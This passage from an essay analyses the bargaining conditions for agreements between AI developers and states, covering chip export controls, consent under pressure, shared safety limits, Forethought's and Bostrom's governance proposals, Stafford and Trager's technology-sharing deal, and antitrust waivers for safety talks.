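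The Chinese lab Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows for licences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies are also clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

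The United States isn't offering these developers a share in a joint AI, so for now the controls only weaken a rival. Even with an offer, the controls might not make agreement more likely. Suppose developer B loses so many chips that its chance of winning a safe race falls from 40% to 20%. Racing is then worth 12 units to B and 48 to A. Together they still need at least 60 of the joint AI's 90 units, so the bargaining range has shifted in A's favour but is no wider.

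Controls can open a bargaining range if B was too optimistic. When each developer put its own chance of winning at 80%, they needed 96 between them and had no deal. If losing its chips convinces B that its chance is only 20%, B needs 12. A deal is then possible even if A becomes certain of winning and demands 60, because together they need only 72. A trade ban like the one against Rhode Island, by contrast, widens the range directly, because it hurts the holdout without making the other parties' alternatives much better.

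A party that applies pressure gives up sales and trade. The target may respond by developing its own supplies or by racing harder while it still can. If it signs, it may leave the deal when the pressure ends.

### Is consent under pressure voluntary?

One answer is that a holdout's agreement is real even if refusing would have left it worse off. Nobody owes a holdout trade or chips, and the other states had no duty to give Rhode Island the benefits of a union whose burdens it wouldn't share. Rhode Island could have stayed independent, though poorer. Its convention debated, voted, and attached a list of amendments it wanted. People also accept jobs because their alternatives are bad, and we usually treat their agreement as real.

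The opposite answer is that a party hasn't freely agreed if the others made its alternative worse to get its signature. John Page of Virginia, Rhode Island's only defender in the House of Representatives, compared the trade bill to the Boston Port Act, Britain's embargo of Boston before the American Revolution. On this view, the vote of 34 to 32 shows only that the delegates feared the penalties. Anyone strong enough to impose penalties could get the same kind of consent to almost any terms.

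The two sides disagree about the baseline. The bill was a threat if Rhode Island had a right to keep trading with its neighbours, but if that trade was a privilege of membership, the Senate was only declining to extend it. The same question applies to chip controls. A country that refuses to sell its own chips seems to be withholding a benefit. That is harder to say of one that stops a data centre in Malaysia from serving a willing Chinese customer, because it is interfering with a deal between two other parties.

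Individual rationality can't settle whether a deal signed under pressure gives the joint AI any legitimacy, which is a moral question. The formula takes dᵢ, how well party i does without a deal, as given, regardless of what made it low. It therefore predicts that a party under enough pressure will sign.

### Agreeing on less

The parties can also change π, the policy they are trying to agree on. Each could keep its own AI and accept common safety limits, instead of sharing one AI with a full compromise objective. Neither then has to give up its chance of winning, so they may be able to agree even when both are overconfident.

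Suppose A and B each think they have an 80% chance of winning, and shared limits would cut the risk that a race ends in catastrophe from 40% to 20%. They could also agree that the winner must devote 20% of its AI's effort to the loser's goals.

| Arrangement | Worth to each developer, by its own estimate | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Race without limits | 48 | (the alternative) |
| Joint AI, half the effort each | 45 | No |
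| Separate AIs with safety limits | 64 | Yes |
| Separate AIs with safety limits and 20% for the loser | 54.4 | Yes |

The limits work here because they leave each developer's chance of winning unchanged. If they slowed A so much that A estimated its own chance at below 60%, it would expect less than 48 and refuse. A leader will therefore check whether a proposed safety rule would affect its rival equally. A smaller agreement also gives up some of the possible gains. If the developers judged the odds accurately, they would get a total of 80 from separate AIs with limits, compared with 90 from a joint AI, and inspectors would have to watch two projects instead of one.

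The guaranteed minimum for the loser is insurance, and neither developer in the table wants it because each expects to win. That changes if they value resources as Drexler suggests. With thousandfold growth, 20% of the total is worth about 79 on a scale where all of it is worth 100, and 80% is worth about 97. The guarantee then raises each developer's expected value from 64 to about 75. It also gives a developer that is falling behind less reason to cut corners. But the winner has to honour the guarantee after it has won, when the loser has the least power to enforce it.

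### A project led by the United States

Forethought's design for an international AGI project combines several of these changes. It would start with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are important to making advanced chips. The group is small partly so that its members can agree faster, and countries outside it could not veto its formation.

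The United States, the strongest party, would hold 52% of the votes. It could decide most questions alone and block any major decision, but it would need other members' support to settle the AI's objective or release a model. In return for accepting this limit, it would get help with costs, access to foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. It could instead build AGI alone and keep full control, so Forethought also suggests ways for the others to make that option worse, such as refusing to supply the machines that make chips or starting a rival project. These threats might work even if they were not very credible, since the United States would give up so little by joining. That is plausible if American leaders expect other countries' help to be important, but less so if they think they can win without it.

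A poor country with no AI industry would give up almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models. In return, it would receive a small part of the reserved equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused, members would exclude it from all AI-related trade. It would therefore have good reason to join, even though it would have hardly any say over the AI's goals.

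China is a harder case because it has a serious AI programme to give up. Forethought encourages it to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. But China couldn't be a founding member, and would have to compete with other countries and companies for the 23% of equity on sale. If China thinks it has even a moderate chance of building AGI alone, the stake it could buy may well be worth less to it than that chance.

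### Shares in an ordinary company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model (2025) requires much less agreement. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and investors from anywhere could buy shares. Foreign governments could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell.

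For the United States, the deal is close to the current arrangement, so it doesn't have to offer much to beat the alternative. The government would keep the power to regulate and tax the companies but promise not to seize them. That promise may be hard to keep if AGI becomes important to national security. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

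People without savings couldn't buy shares and would have very little influence, unless a government or charity invested for them. Bostrom replies that they would have even less under a purely American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership. That makes the model better than one realistic alternative, but it could still be unfair to them.

No holdout can block this arrangement, because no party has to stop building its own AI. For the same reason, it may not end a race. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China would probably continue their own projects, but thinks that owning part of the leading company might make those projects less urgent.

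### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a deal between two states, a leader and a laggard. The laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, they race. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to be the first to develop transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race in their model. The laggard gets a growing supply of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new systems.

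When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the leader is ahead by a moderate amount, which in one example is exactly two discoveries. With a lead of one, the laggard's chance of winning is good enough that it prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. The leader may therefore offer nothing to a state too far behind to win, unless that state's research could cause accidents the leader wants to prevent.

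Giving the laggard money can fail where sharing technology works. The leader moves further ahead while it pays, until it has no reason to continue. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before then. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to race if the leader cheats.

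Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to an early draft by the United States and the Soviet Union that would have banned them from getting any. Several of these states could have built a bomb within about a decade. The final version, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968, also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. But some studies have found that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. Similarly, a technology that helps a laggard's economy could also help it build a dangerous AI later.

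The American chip rule withholds technology and may widen the gap, which is the opposite of what this model supports. In the model, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to deal but the leader less willing. If the rule works very well, the United States may see no reason to offer China anything.

### Deals between companies

Companies that agree to slow down or combine their projects may also break competition law. Customers could sue, for example by alleging that public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety.

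Legal risk lowers EUᵢ for every company that signs. An even split of the joint AI is worth 45 to A, and racing is worth 36. A 20% chance of a penalty of 50 would lower the deal's value for A to 35, so A would race. An antitrust waiver would remove that risk, but it would also weaken the law's protection of customers, who take no part in the talks and could face higher prices or slower progress.

A narrow antitrust waiver might cover shared safety limits, but a joint AI that replaced several competing products would need a much broader one. In the version of Bostrom's model with a single AGI company, the government could agree not to enforce antitrust law while that company bought its competitors.
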